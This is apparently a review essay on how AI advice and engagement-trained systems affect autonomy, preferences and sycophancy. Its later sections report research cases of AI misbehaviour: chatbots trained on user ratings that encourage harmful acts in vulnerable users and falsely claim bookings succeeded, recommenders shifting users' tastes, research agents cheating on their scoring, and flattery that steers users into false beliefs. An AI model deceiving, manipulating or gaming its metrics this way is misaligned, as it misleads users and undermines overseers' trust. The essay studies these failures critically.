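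It is also unclear whether anyone is enjoying that life. A reader of the essay suggested that wearers might become less and less conscious until they had no experiences. A reader of the original parable proposed something similar, and Alexander answered that he couldn't rule it out but didn't expect it. Another reader asked who cares *who* is living such a good life. Alexander asked in return whether that reader would swallow a parasitic worm that would eat their brain, absorb their goals and then live much the same life, only better. Most people would presumably refuse, but someone who shares the essay's theory of identity could consistently accept, and nothing else in the parable settles the matter.

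No one has to settle this question for real assistants. The essay points out that disuse doesn't destroy a neocortex, and grants that warnings about relying on present chatbots may be right. A woman who consults a chatbot every evening plainly survives, but she may still have lost something.

### Acting for oneself

The philosopher Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined a tank in which neuropsychologists stimulate a person's brain to give her any experiences she likes, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. She picks two years of experiences at a time from a large library, and while she is inside she believes that they are really happening. Nozick expected most readers to refuse to plug in for life. Applied to delegation, his argument goes roughly like this:

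1. People would refuse a lifetime of perfect experiences in a machine.
2. They would refuse because they want to do things and be a certain sort of person, in contact with reality, and not merely to feel as if they were.
3. Someone whose adviser makes all her choices gets the results of acting without really acting.

So she is missing something worth having, however happy she is.

The earring's wearer has real money and real children, unlike someone in Nozick's tank. She is closer to the user of his result machine, which produces in the world whatever result a person would have produced. Nozick's complaint about all these machines was "their living of our lives for us". *The Experience Machine*, a University of Notre Dame teaching page, combines them in one example. A person uses one machine to become a talented doctor, another to produce a cure for the common cold, and a third to have the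 experience of discovering it. The question is whether this would be worth as much to her as training as a doctor and finding the cure herself.

Critics doubt that refusing the tank reveals a love of reality. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, argues that risk aversion and status quo bias could explain the refusal. In an inverted version of the story, people learn that their present lives are simulated and can choose to unplug. De Brigard takes their responses as further evidence of these biases, since people may just be reluctant to leave the life they know. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* describes an experiment in which Weijers tried to remove these distortions by asking 82 people what a man named Boris should do for his own good. The machine received 54.5% of the votes. In a sample that small, this is hard to distinguish from an even split, so the result is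 stronger evidence against Nozick's confidence about what people would choose than for the view that only feelings matter.

Nozick has another example that doesn't ask anyone to give up a familiar life. A man is happy because he believes that critics admire his work and that his wife and children love him. In fact, the critics are laughing at him, his wife is having affairs and his children detest him. Few people would wish this life on their own child. The example is good evidence that people care about more than feelings, but here they care about whether the man's beliefs are true. It doesn't show that people must make every choice themselves.

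That claim is more plausible for some choices than others. One of Alexander's readers pointed out that a person solving a Sudoku may want to do the reasoning, so being told the answer doesn't help. Another compared the earring to a chess program, which could improve his moves but would make the game boring or turn it into cheating. Doing the reasoning may also matter when someone chooses a husband or decides whether to forgive a friend. It usually doesn't matter when choosing a bus route, and a person could hand over many such choices without losing anything.

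### Approving of the influence

Reflective endorsement, the test that failed on Judy, suggests a different account of what delegation can cost:

1. A choice is fully a person's own only if she would approve of how she came to make it, once she knew the facts and had thought them over.
2. People sometimes follow machines in ways they wouldn't approve of if they understood them.

So in those cases they lose some autonomy, even if they choose well.

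This account handles many ordinary cases sensibly. The essayist who approves of stimulants keeps full autonomy, while someone who finds out that her chatbot softened its opinion because she sounded upset may feel that it was managing her. The account also allows for delegation without any loss of autonomy, as when the woman with the ideal chatbot learns exactly how it influences her and still approves. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) relies on a similar idea when it calls for systems that help users recognise patterns in these relationships that they wouldn't endorse if they were aware of them.

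However, a system can also shape the judgement people use when they endorse its influence. Suppose that the woman valued frank friends when she first opened the chatbot. It is always patient and soothing, and after a year she thinks that frankness is mostly rudeness. She would have objected to this change if someone had described it to her in advance, but now she reads the same description and is grateful. Giving her earlier self the final say would rule out too much, since a fifteen-year-old could then veto most of what she will later learn to love. But if her later self decides, she will approve of any influence that changes her standards thoroughly enough.

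Asking her at every step doesn't help. Suppose her outlook could be placed on a scale from 0 to 100, and she would approve any change of up to five points but reject a larger one. Twenty changes, each with her approval, could take her from 0 to 100, though she would never have agreed to that at the start. The programmer in Ngo's story joins a group mind in much this way.

More information may not help either. Ifländer and colleagues point out that emotions direct attention, so someone whose emotional responses have changed also notices different things. She may not notice what she has stopped caring about. She could read an accurate report on how the chatbot had changed her and find nothing worrying in it.

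Endorsement is still worth something when the system did little to shape the judgement behind it. The essayist's approval of stimulants is fairly good evidence because it persists after the drug has worn off. The woman could test hers by putting the chatbot away for a month, talking to a brother who knew her before she had it, and listening to someone who thinks frankness matters. A long-term wearer of the earring couldn't do anything comparable. But nobody's judgement is wholly independent, since parents and schools have already shaped it, so the test can only make us more or less confident. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to make autonomy measurable, and particularly to separate legitimate changes in preference from undue influence.

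### Abilities that need practice

Good advice might also do harm later, by leaving the user less capable:

1. People keep up their ability to judge advice, find words and calm themselves by using it.
2. A system that does these things for them gives them less practice.

So good help can leave them less able to manage without it.

*When Good Design Becomes the Problem* (Kim, 2026) suggests how people could lose something even when a chatbot describes their feelings well. Kim interprets research on putting feelings into words as showing that searching for the right word helps regulate an emotion, whichever word the person ends up with. A chatbot that returns a polished summary while the user is still searching may therefore cut the process short, even if the summary is accurate. Therapists also reflect their clients' words back to them, but then they wait, whereas a chatbot does it again in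 the next message. Kim presents this as an open question and notes that researchers have no measure of how much searching a chatbot has prevented.

People give up skills all the time and are often no worse off. Hardly anyone with a phone needs to navigate by the stars. Help can also teach, and one of Alexander's readers said that if she learned faster with the earring than without it, she would consider it a learning aid. So the claim that a particular kind of help weakens a particular ability needs evidence.

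The argument is strongest for abilities people need to supervise the helper. Someone who can no longer recognise bad advice about friendship won't notice when the chatbot starts giving it. Kirk and colleagues mention "friction by design" as a remedy, which means adding barriers that discourage users from asking for help so that they stay able to do without it. The woman with the ideal chatbot might reasonably find this irritating. If her chatbot never fails and never goes away, losing the ability to manage alone harms her only if that ability is valuable in itself, a view close to Nozick's claim about acting.

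### What she owes her friend

Now suppose that the woman was the one who cancelled three dinners, and her chatbot writes the apology. It is better than anything she would have written. The friend is touched, and they make up. Both women are happier, but the friend may still have a complaint:

1. Someone who has let a friend down owes her some thought about what she did, as well as a message.
2. The friend takes the apology as a sign of that thought.
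3. A chatbot can write the apology when the sender has hardly thought about it.

So the friend may receive less than the sender owes her while believing that she has received all of it.

She is then in a similar but milder position to Nozick's deceived man. Bhat and Long (2025), in *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth*, describe part of the problem by distinguishing emotional plausibility, the illusion that a chatbot understands, from emotional truth, the user's recognition that it doesn't feel anything. They are concerned with users, who can at least know that they are talking to software, whereas the friend sees only a warm message with the woman's name on it. Ifländer and colleagues stress that people in her position can't identify, let alone contest, the influence of a system they have never used, though the researchers' main concern is relationships that wither or sour because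 one person confides in a chatbot.

People have always borrowed words from greetings cards, etiquette books and sisters who write well. A man who rejects five chatbot drafts because none of them admits what he did has thought harder about his apology than one who types "sorry!!" unaided. The friend's real complaint is therefore about missing thought and a false impression, not borrowed words. Telling the friend about the chatbot would correct the false impression, but it wouldn't supply the thought. Whether the sender could explain what she meant by "I took you for granted" is a better test of that thought than whether she wrote the words herself.

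### The case for relying on machines

An argument that condemned every kind of reliance would also condemn ordinary help that few people object to. People ask friends whether they are right to be angry, and see therapists to learn why they are so often angry. They take medication that changes their moods, and copy the form of a condolence letter from a book. Few of us think less of a widow whose thank-you notes all follow the same pattern.

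Some people also can't find the words alone, perhaps because they are grieving, are writing in a second language or have never learned to refuse a request politely. Without the chatbot's draft they might send nothing. For someone with nobody to ask, the chatbot should be compared with another evening of worrying alone, not with a wise friend. Kirk and colleagues cite users who say that AI companions ease their loneliness, and some for whom the companion's support seems to have helped prevent suicide. Even Nozick did not object to occasional use of his machine, which he thought might teach people something or provide pleasures that were acceptable in limited doses.

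Chatbots do differ from these older supports. A friend gets tired of the subject and may know the other person's side of it. A chatbot is available all night and, unlike an etiquette book, can adapt to its user. Kirk and colleagues add that people accept advice more readily from those they feel close to, so a chatbot that someone has grown fond of may be harder to disagree with than a book. These differences are reasons to pay attention to how often a person uses a chatbot and for what, but they don't show that she would be better off without it.

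### Socioaffective alignment, affective safety and affective sovereignty

Researchers have recently proposed several standards for AI systems beyond giving users what they ask for. Kirk and colleagues propose one called socioaffective alignment. AI alignment usually means getting a system to pursue human goals, and much of the research assumes that those goals are stable and exist before anyone uses the system. In a long relationship with a user, a chatbot is partly responsible for changes in both her goals and her opinion of it. A developer who measures success by either is therefore using a standard that the chatbot has influenced.

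Kirk and colleagues call the main danger social reward hacking. In ordinary reward hacking, a system scores well in a way its designers didn't intend, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it has more mess to clean up. In social reward hacking, a system uses social cues to shape what a user wants or perceives, and gains longer conversations or better ratings in a way that harms her long-term well-being. They also identify three conflicts within the user. Her present wishes may conflict with her future interests, her self-determination with the system's influence, and her attachment to an AI with her need for other people. They connect these conflicts with the psychological needs for competence, autonomy and relatedness.

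This is another reason not to assume that satisfied users are well served. By these standards, the earring would satisfy its wearer's wishes while leaving her without competence or autonomy. But Kirk and colleagues mostly pose the conflicts as questions, and don't say how much present comfort a system should give up for future growth, or who should decide when the user disagrees.

Ifländer and colleagues object that socioaffective alignment deals with how systems should relate to users but doesn't establish which emotional effects are impermissible. Under their alternative, affective safety, a system is safe to the extent that it doesn't cause harm through its relationship to human emotion. Harm includes damage to a person's well-being, emotional autonomy, or ability to regulate her feelings or act as herself, whether or not she recognises it. Besides self-alienation, they also count damage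 to relationships and the unfairness of systems that misread some groups' emotions, for example by attributing anger to Black people.

Affective safety has the advantage that it covers the friend as well as the user and doesn't depend on the user's endorsement. But if a woman says she is happy and acting as herself, someone else needs good grounds for telling her she isn't, and Ifländer and colleagues offer no threshold for deciding. They acknowledge that the field lacks measures of lost autonomy and that users' own reports can't be enough.

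Kim defines affective sovereignty as a design right under which a system that infers or influences a person's feelings must leave her with final authority over what they mean. For instance, she must be able to overrule the system, and it must sometimes abstain from interpreting. Kim also proposes an Interpretive Override Score, the share of conversational turns in which the system interprets the user's emotion before she has done so herself. In simulations, safeguards reduced the score from 32.4% to 14.1%. Kim had planned a study with 48 people but had not yet run it.

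Inoshita (2026), in *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?*, tries to derive the same right from the limits of measurement. Imagine asking many people to label the emotion in a message. The proportions choosing each label form what Inoshita calls its meaning distribution, θ, and the Shannon entropy H(θ) measures how ambiguous the message is. If five people label it and two choose "confused", two "disappointed" and one "neutral", the measured entropy is about 1.52 bits. Small samples give an estimate that is too low on average:

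E[H(θ̂ₙ)] ≤ H(θ)

Here θ̂ₙ is the distribution among n labellers, and E is the average over possible samples. With one labeller, for example, the measured entropy is always zero, however ambiguous the message is. Adding labellers removes this error, but if people really are divided about the message, it remains ambiguous, even if a program answers "confused" with 95% confidence.

Inoshita adds that nobody should treat a system's output as the final word on a quantity the system cannot recover even in principle, just as nobody should use a scale marked in grams to settle a difference of half a gram. The person having the emotion knows most about its context, so she should have the final word.

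The phrase "in principle" is the weak point. Inoshita defines θ as the distribution that emerges as the number of labellers grows without limit, so a large enough sample could estimate it well, even if the ambiguity never goes away. The distribution also describes disagreement among strangers, who may be divided over a message even when its writer knows she is disappointed. A chatbot that has read her last 500 messages may know it too. Her claim to the final word therefore rests mainly on her knowledge of the context and on the idea that people should decide matters that closely concern them. Inoshita defends that authority as a responsibility for making sense of one's own feelings, which doesn't require the writer to be infallible.

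Even if she has this right, exercising it may not protect her, because a chatbot can influence her judgement and then leave the final decision to her. This is the problem with reflective endorsement again. Kim has found a subtler gap in the Interpretive Override Score. Suppose the woman types that she is sort of let down, sort of fine, and maybe a bit relieved that dinner is off. The chatbot replies that she is feeling disappointed, leaving out her relief, and she agrees. The score registers nothing because she spoke first and had the last word.

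## Why systems trained on engagement or approval could change what people want

Nobody earned anything from the woman's ideal chatbot. Companies that run real chatbots and feeds need to know whether a change has improved them, but can't directly observe whether users are better off. Instead, they measure minutes, clicks, return visits or thumbs-up ratings, and train the system to raise one of these counts. At first this usually helps users too, because a feed full of broken links does badly on any measure. Once the easy improvements have been made, more of the remaining ways to raise the count may do nothing for users or make them worse off, and the gap between the count and the benefit grows.

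Suppose a company tests two feeds. People watch the first for 20 minutes and rate its effect on their evening at +2, where zero means they would have been just as happy without it. They watch the second for 45 minutes and rate its effect at −1. A ranker (the program that selects which items to show) trained to maximize minutes watched will pick the second feed, because the ratings play no part in its training.

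Adding satisfaction to the score helps only if the company gives it enough weight. If the company counts one point of satisfaction as w minutes, the better feed scores 20 + 2w and the other scores 45 − w. The better feed scores higher only when w is more than about 8.3.

### Watching more than one wants

This problem can arise even when a company means well. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that wants only to make its users happy but can measure only how long they stay. The paper compares it to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and kindly refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it might have been the right thing.

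In the model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each item, the impulsive self is hooked with probability p and goes straight on to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. If the impulsive self isn't hooked, the reflective self decides whether to stay. While the user is still interested, each item is worth v to her on average, and she remains interested after each one with probability q. For each item, she also gives up W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. The researchers treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones.

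A visit therefore has two phases. The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. The impulsive self then keeps her there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, which are worth nothing to her and cost W each. Adding the phases together gives

expected items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Moreishness raises the first total and lowers the second. With W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.9, for example, the results are:

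| Moreishness (p) | Items watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| Above 0.83 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, her reflective self can see that a visit would leave her worse off, so she stops opening the app. A company that tracks only the length of visits would see engagement climb steadily until she suddenly quit. Its data would look the same if visits had reached 15 items because the content improved. If nothing were moreish and she stayed interested for all 15 items, her net benefit would be 7.5.

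Moreish content isn't always bad for people, since it may also be more enjoyable. Suppose v rises by 0.04 for every 0.1 increase in p. Her net benefit then rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, and falls after that, reaching zero when p is about 0.9. A platform that removed everything moreish would leave her slightly worse off than one that kept p at 0.5.

The user in this model knows how a visit is likely to affect her, so she would never open the 45-minute feed that leaves her at −1. People would keep using such a feed only if they misjudged its effect on them or had another reason to use it, such as friends who post nowhere else. The model also assumes that her tastes don't change.

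### Making the user easier to satisfy

If users' tastes can change, a system can also raise its score by changing them. Suppose a platform has ten thousand football clips and forty pottery clips. A user who comes to prefer football will find more to click on next month. If training counts next month's clicks, it will reinforce whatever moved her towards football, even though no engineer asked for that.

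In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested the idea on simulated users. They represented each user's taste as a direction on a circle and started everyone near 130 degrees. They also made users' choices more predictable around 80 and 270 degrees, so a recommender could get more engagement from users whose tastes moved there. One recommender maximised engagement with the user's next choice. Another used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by a score, to maximise engagement over a series of choices.

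The far-sighted recommender got more engagement than the short-sighted one, 7.49 against 5.71. But when the researchers scored users' choices by their original tastes, the far-sighted recommender got −0.08 and the short-sighted one got 1.99. Users of the far-sighted recommender liked what they were watching, but they would have got nothing from it before their tastes changed. The short-sighted recommender also shifted tastes, though less.

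Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that starting tastes are a crude standard, because people's tastes also change on their own. They therefore estimated how tastes would have developed if users had seen a random selection of items, a rough stand-in for having no recommender. The far-sighted system did even worse by this standard, at −1.09 against 2.01. When they trained it to do well by both standards as well as on engagement, its scores on the two standards rose to 6.21 and 4.57. Engagement fell to 5.28, about 30% lower than before, which a company might be reluctant to accept.

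The researchers chose a setting in which shifting tastes would increase engagement. The experiment therefore shows that training for engagement can be enough to shift preferences when such an opportunity exists. It doesn't show that any real feed has done this, and according to the paper, nobody had yet measured how much this happens in practice.

### Why human ratings reward agreement

Chatbots learn from approval more directly. After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a separate program, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. Further training then makes the chatbot more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

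In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) labelled the features of answers that people had compared in a dataset published by the AI company Anthropic, and estimated how well each feature predicted which answer people preferred. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors. People were also more likely to prefer an answer if it was truthful.

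*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) narrows this finding by considering whether the user was right. In three sets of comparisons, the preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common. The widest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate, and preferring an answer that correctly agrees with the user doesn't reward flattery.

Training can magnify even a modest bias. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of RLHF in which

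new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

where r is the answer's reward score and β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. Suppose a user believes something false, the model initially agrees with her 30% of the time, and agreeing answers score one point more than corrections. With β = 1, agreement rises to 54%, and with β = 2 it rises to 76%. If corrections score one point more instead, β = 1 reduces agreement to 14%. The starting point matters too, because a model that initially agreed only 1% of the time would still agree less than 3% of the time at β = 1.

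How strongly raters feel can matter more than how often they prefer agreement. Suppose a model has ten equally common ways of agreeing with the false belief. Raters prefer each of the first nine to a correction 60% of the time, but the tenth is so fawning that they prefer it only 1% of the time. Reward models commonly convert such percentages into log-odds, and here the average log-odds slightly favour the correction. Light training would therefore make this model less sycophantic, although raters usually preferred agreement.

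Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies to each that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them all. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, picking the highest-scoring reply from larger batches made agreement more common, while on the others it made agreement rarer. Training with the same reward model can therefore make a chatbot more honest about some things and more flattering about others.

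Shapira and colleagues also suspect that the bias is strongest when users rate replies to their own questions, because they may hold the mistaken belief they are asking about. This has not been tested by the researchers, but it would apply whenever a company trains a chatbot on its own users' thumbs-up ratings.

### Training on users' own ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tried this kind of training with simulated users. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate its replies. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, because those users rewarded encouragement. In another setting, the ticket-booking tool failed without the user seeing,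 and the chatbot learned to say the booking had gone through.

Most people who ask for help with an addiction presumably don't want encouragement to relapse, so the researchers reduced the share of users who would reward it. Even when only 2% of users would do so, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving everyone else suitable advice. It could identify these users from background details which hinted, for example, that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. A random sample of 50 conversations would include, on average, only one with a user from this group. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference from the original model.

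The remedies they tried worked only partly. Adding safety examples, even up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful advice, though it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. In the booking setting, filtering out harmful conversations with another language model stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

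### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A milder case followed a few months later in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

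The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of feedback and memory, each of which had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably increased sycophancy further, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI had also seen memory of earlier conversations worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

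Before OpenAI released the update, its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, giving a small group of users the new version and comparing their reactions with other users'. The group seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it despite the testers' doubts.

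The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching this fault because they relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, which are close to what the new training signal rewarded. A model that has learned to win approval should do well on such tests whether or not it has become more helpful.

By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first and shorter account, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

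Compared with a simulation, this is stronger evidence that training on approval can make a widely used chatbot more sycophantic. But the explanation is OpenAI's own early assessment, and the company doesn't report an experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. It also doesn't report whether those few days changed what any user believed or wanted.

### How flattery could mislead a careful reasoner

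*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) tests whether sensible people could see through a flattering chatbot. It models a user who reasons perfectly, in the sense that she revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the mathematical rule for updating a probability in the light of evidence. She starts out thinking vaccines are equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and in the model they are safe.

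In each round, she voices one of the two views, and the more she believes a view, the more often she voices it. The chatbot then receives two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth, and tells her about one. When it is impartial, it picks one at random, but when it is sycophantic, it reports whatever best supports what she just said and makes something up if necessary. The researchers varied the share of sycophantic replies from none to all and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting.

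A user who trusts the chatbot multiplies her odds on a view by 1.5 whenever she hears evidence for it, so she becomes 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous once she has heard twelve more reports for that view than against it. This hardly ever happened with an impartial chatbot. It was significantly more common when 10% of replies were sycophantic, and it happened in half the conversations when all replies were.

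Banning false statements made this rarer but didn't prevent it, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to mention. If the user says that vaccines are dangerous, a chatbot that always flatters needs only one of its two pieces of evidence to support her view. Each piece has a 40% chance of being misleading, so the chance that at least one is misleading is 64%. If she says that vaccines are safe, the chance that the chatbot can agree with her is 84%. Given these figures, once her confidence that vaccines are safe drops below about 29%, the chatbot's reports will on average lower it further.

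Warning the user also helped but did not fully protect her. Chandra and colleagues told her exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies and let her estimate from the conversation how often it was flattering her. She was still misled more often than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of its replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, the flattery was so obvious that she discounted what the chatbot said. A chatbot restricted to true statements misled her more often than one that made things up, probably because selective truths are harder to detect.

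### What simulated users leave out

Chandra and colleagues argue that if an ideal reasoner is vulnerable, it should be no surprise if real people are too. But the user in their model hears about vaccines only from the chatbot. A real person may also have a doctor and a sceptical sister, and may get bored and stop chatting long before the hundredth round. She may also be too stubborn to change her mind, whereas an ideal reasoner has to take every report seriously. On the other hand, Du and colleagues point out that people often flatter one another in front of bystanders, who may ridicule it, while chatbots usually flatter in private. Real people could therefore be either more or less vulnerable than the model suggests.

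Williams and colleagues chose the 2% share of vulnerable users in their experiment rather than measuring it. They don't know how many real people would reward harmful encouragement, or whether those people would keep doing so after suffering the consequences. In one of their settings, the simulated users enjoyed the harmful thing the chatbot had steered them towards and then rated the conversation more highly, which the researchers call unrealistic. Real tastes in entertainment also don't sit on a circle with two places where people become predictable.

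Researchers can still use simulated users to test whether a training method would exploit a weakness if people had it. Training a chatbot to encourage real addicts would be hard to justify, and researchers can't directly observe a real person's true preferences to measure how much those preferences have changed. But to find out how common such weaknesses are and how much harm follows, researchers need experiments on people who use flattering chatbots and field studies of real feeds.

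### Attempts at repair

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests looked good, and sometimes offer new versions to volunteers first. OpenAI gave no figure in either of its accounts for how much these changes would reduce flattery.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. In the example where agreeing answers score one point too many, the right penalty is one point, which keeps agreement at its original 30%. The penalty doesn't reduce agreement below that level because it is designed only to stop training from making the model more sycophantic. It also requires a program that can recognise agreement, which is difficult when the user only implies a belief. The researchers have not yet trained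 a model with their version of the penalty.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models, using about half an hour of training on one processor for each attempt. Sycophancy, which they defined as giving in to a user's stated belief instead of sticking to the truth, improved least. After 221 attempts, the best method had closed 26% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, which would raise a score of 60 out of 100 to about 70. The best method for reward hacking closed 96% of the gap.

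The best of four ideas from human researchers closed 12% of the sycophancy gap. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results, and because the highest of 221 noisy scores is probably partly luck. But the agents' leading method also improved results on a test they had never seen, and one of their methods worked on a model twice the size. Nearly all their attempts trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Anthropic, where two of the three researchers worked, says the agents got cleaner examples by adjusting the model's internal activity while it wrote them.

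The agents sometimes optimized for the score at the expense of its purpose, much as a ranking system optimizes for minutes of engagement. A monitoring program found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts across all ten problems. In one case, an agent planned to copy the format of a sycophancy test into its training data and pass this off as a general pattern.

The tests also cover only part of the problem. It is fairly easy to check whether a model has accepted a wrong date or sum, but there is no reference answer for whether the woman's friend was selfish or whether the woman has every right to be furious. Du and colleagues call these cases cognitive and affective sycophancy.

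How much current models still flatter their users is less clear. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Fanous and colleagues that found sycophancy rates of 50–70% on test questions across leading models of the time, many of which have since been replaced. For Claude Opus 4.8, Chen and colleagues report that Anthropic's full alignment training closed 72% of the gap on an audit of all ten problems together, but this combined score doesn't show how much of the remaining gap is sycophancy. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, also from 2026, found that models still soften their judgements for users who seem distressed. The problem clearly persists, but none of these figures measures how often it occurs in everyday conversations.

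### Retention and satisfaction

Companies can reply that they don't train only on time spent and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. They also measure satisfaction and whether people come back the next month, and flattery can hurt both. Someone whose chatbot praised a hopeless business plan may cancel her subscription when the business fails. OpenAI's conduct gives this reply some support. It promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily, and it withdrew the GPT-4o update within days, partly because of user feedback. The promise is weaker evidence than the withdrawal, because OpenAI did not report how much weight it would give to satisfaction or what difference this made.

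Retention is only a partial safeguard. In the example based on Kleinberg and colleagues, the user quits only when p rises above 0.83, so retention counts against moreish content only beyond that point. At 0.8 she keeps coming back, although each visit gives her a net benefit of 1 instead of a possible 5. A company guided by retention would avoid driving her away, but it would have no reason to raise her benefit to 5.

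Asking people whether they are satisfied is better, because it would show that the 45-minute feed leaves them at −1. It works less well if the system has changed what satisfies them. In the experiment by Carroll and colleagues, the recommender optimised over a longer period shifted tastes further, because a change in taste takes time to benefit the recommender. So although measuring satisfaction over a longer period should discourage flattery that users come to regret, it could encourage influence that they come to like. To detect that influence, a company would have to compare what its users want with what similar people who hadn't used the system want, or with what the users said they wanted before they started.

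## Experiments on flattering and companionable chatbots

Researchers have also tested flattering and affectionate chatbots on people, because simulated users can't apologise to anyone or miss a chatbot. The most prominent such study is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), published in *Science*. It measures how often chatbots take their users' side, then tests how this affects people who have fallen out with someone.

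### How often chatbots take the user's side

Suppose a user writes that she thinks she did something wrong, and the chatbot replies that she did what was right for her. It has contradicted her and flattered her at the same time, so a test that looks only for agreement would miss it. Cheng and colleagues call this social sycophancy and measure it by an endorsement rate:

endorsement rate = replies endorsing the user's action / (replies endorsing it + replies explicitly not endorsing it)

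The researchers gave 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, 11,587 prompts of three kinds. The first kind was 3,027 ordinary requests for advice that newspaper-style columnists or Reddit users had already answered. The human answers endorsed the person's action 39% of the time. The paper reports the models' average rate as "48% higher", but labels this figure as the difference from 39%, so it seems to be in percentage points. That would put the models at about 87%.

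The second kind was 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. The researchers kept only posts where readers had voted against the writer, so the human rate of siding with the writer is zero. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these posts. A second group of readers would presumably have sided with some of the writers too, but Cheng and colleagues report that the result holds with other baselines, such as the judgements of paid online workers.

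The third kind was 6,560 statements about doing something potentially harmful, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work. The endorsement rate was 47%, but this counts only replies that explicitly took a side, and most didn't. The typical model took a side on about 1,430 of the statements, so it explicitly endorsed about one in ten of the full set. Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title reports that models still endorsed actions much more than people did when the researchers counted the remaining replies in other ways. They tested the models between March and August 2025, and companies have released many newer ones since.

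### Disputes and apologies

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes where Reddit users had blamed the poster and GPT-4o had not. Each participant read a reply that either sided with the poster or agreed with the Reddit users, then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute.

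In the third, more realistic experiment, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had told the chatbot to treat the participant's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

Participants in all three experiments rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to make amends. The second rating combined their willingness to apologise, to do something to improve the situation and to change something about themselves. The table gives the average rating after a flattering reply minus the average after a critical one.

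| Experiment | Participants | In the right | Willing to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, varying its stated source | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own dispute, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest when people discussed their own conflicts. They may have been harder to sway because they remembered what had happened, and each also described a different conflict. Even so, a few minutes of conversation raised their sense of being in the right by about 25% and lowered their willingness to make amends by about 10%.

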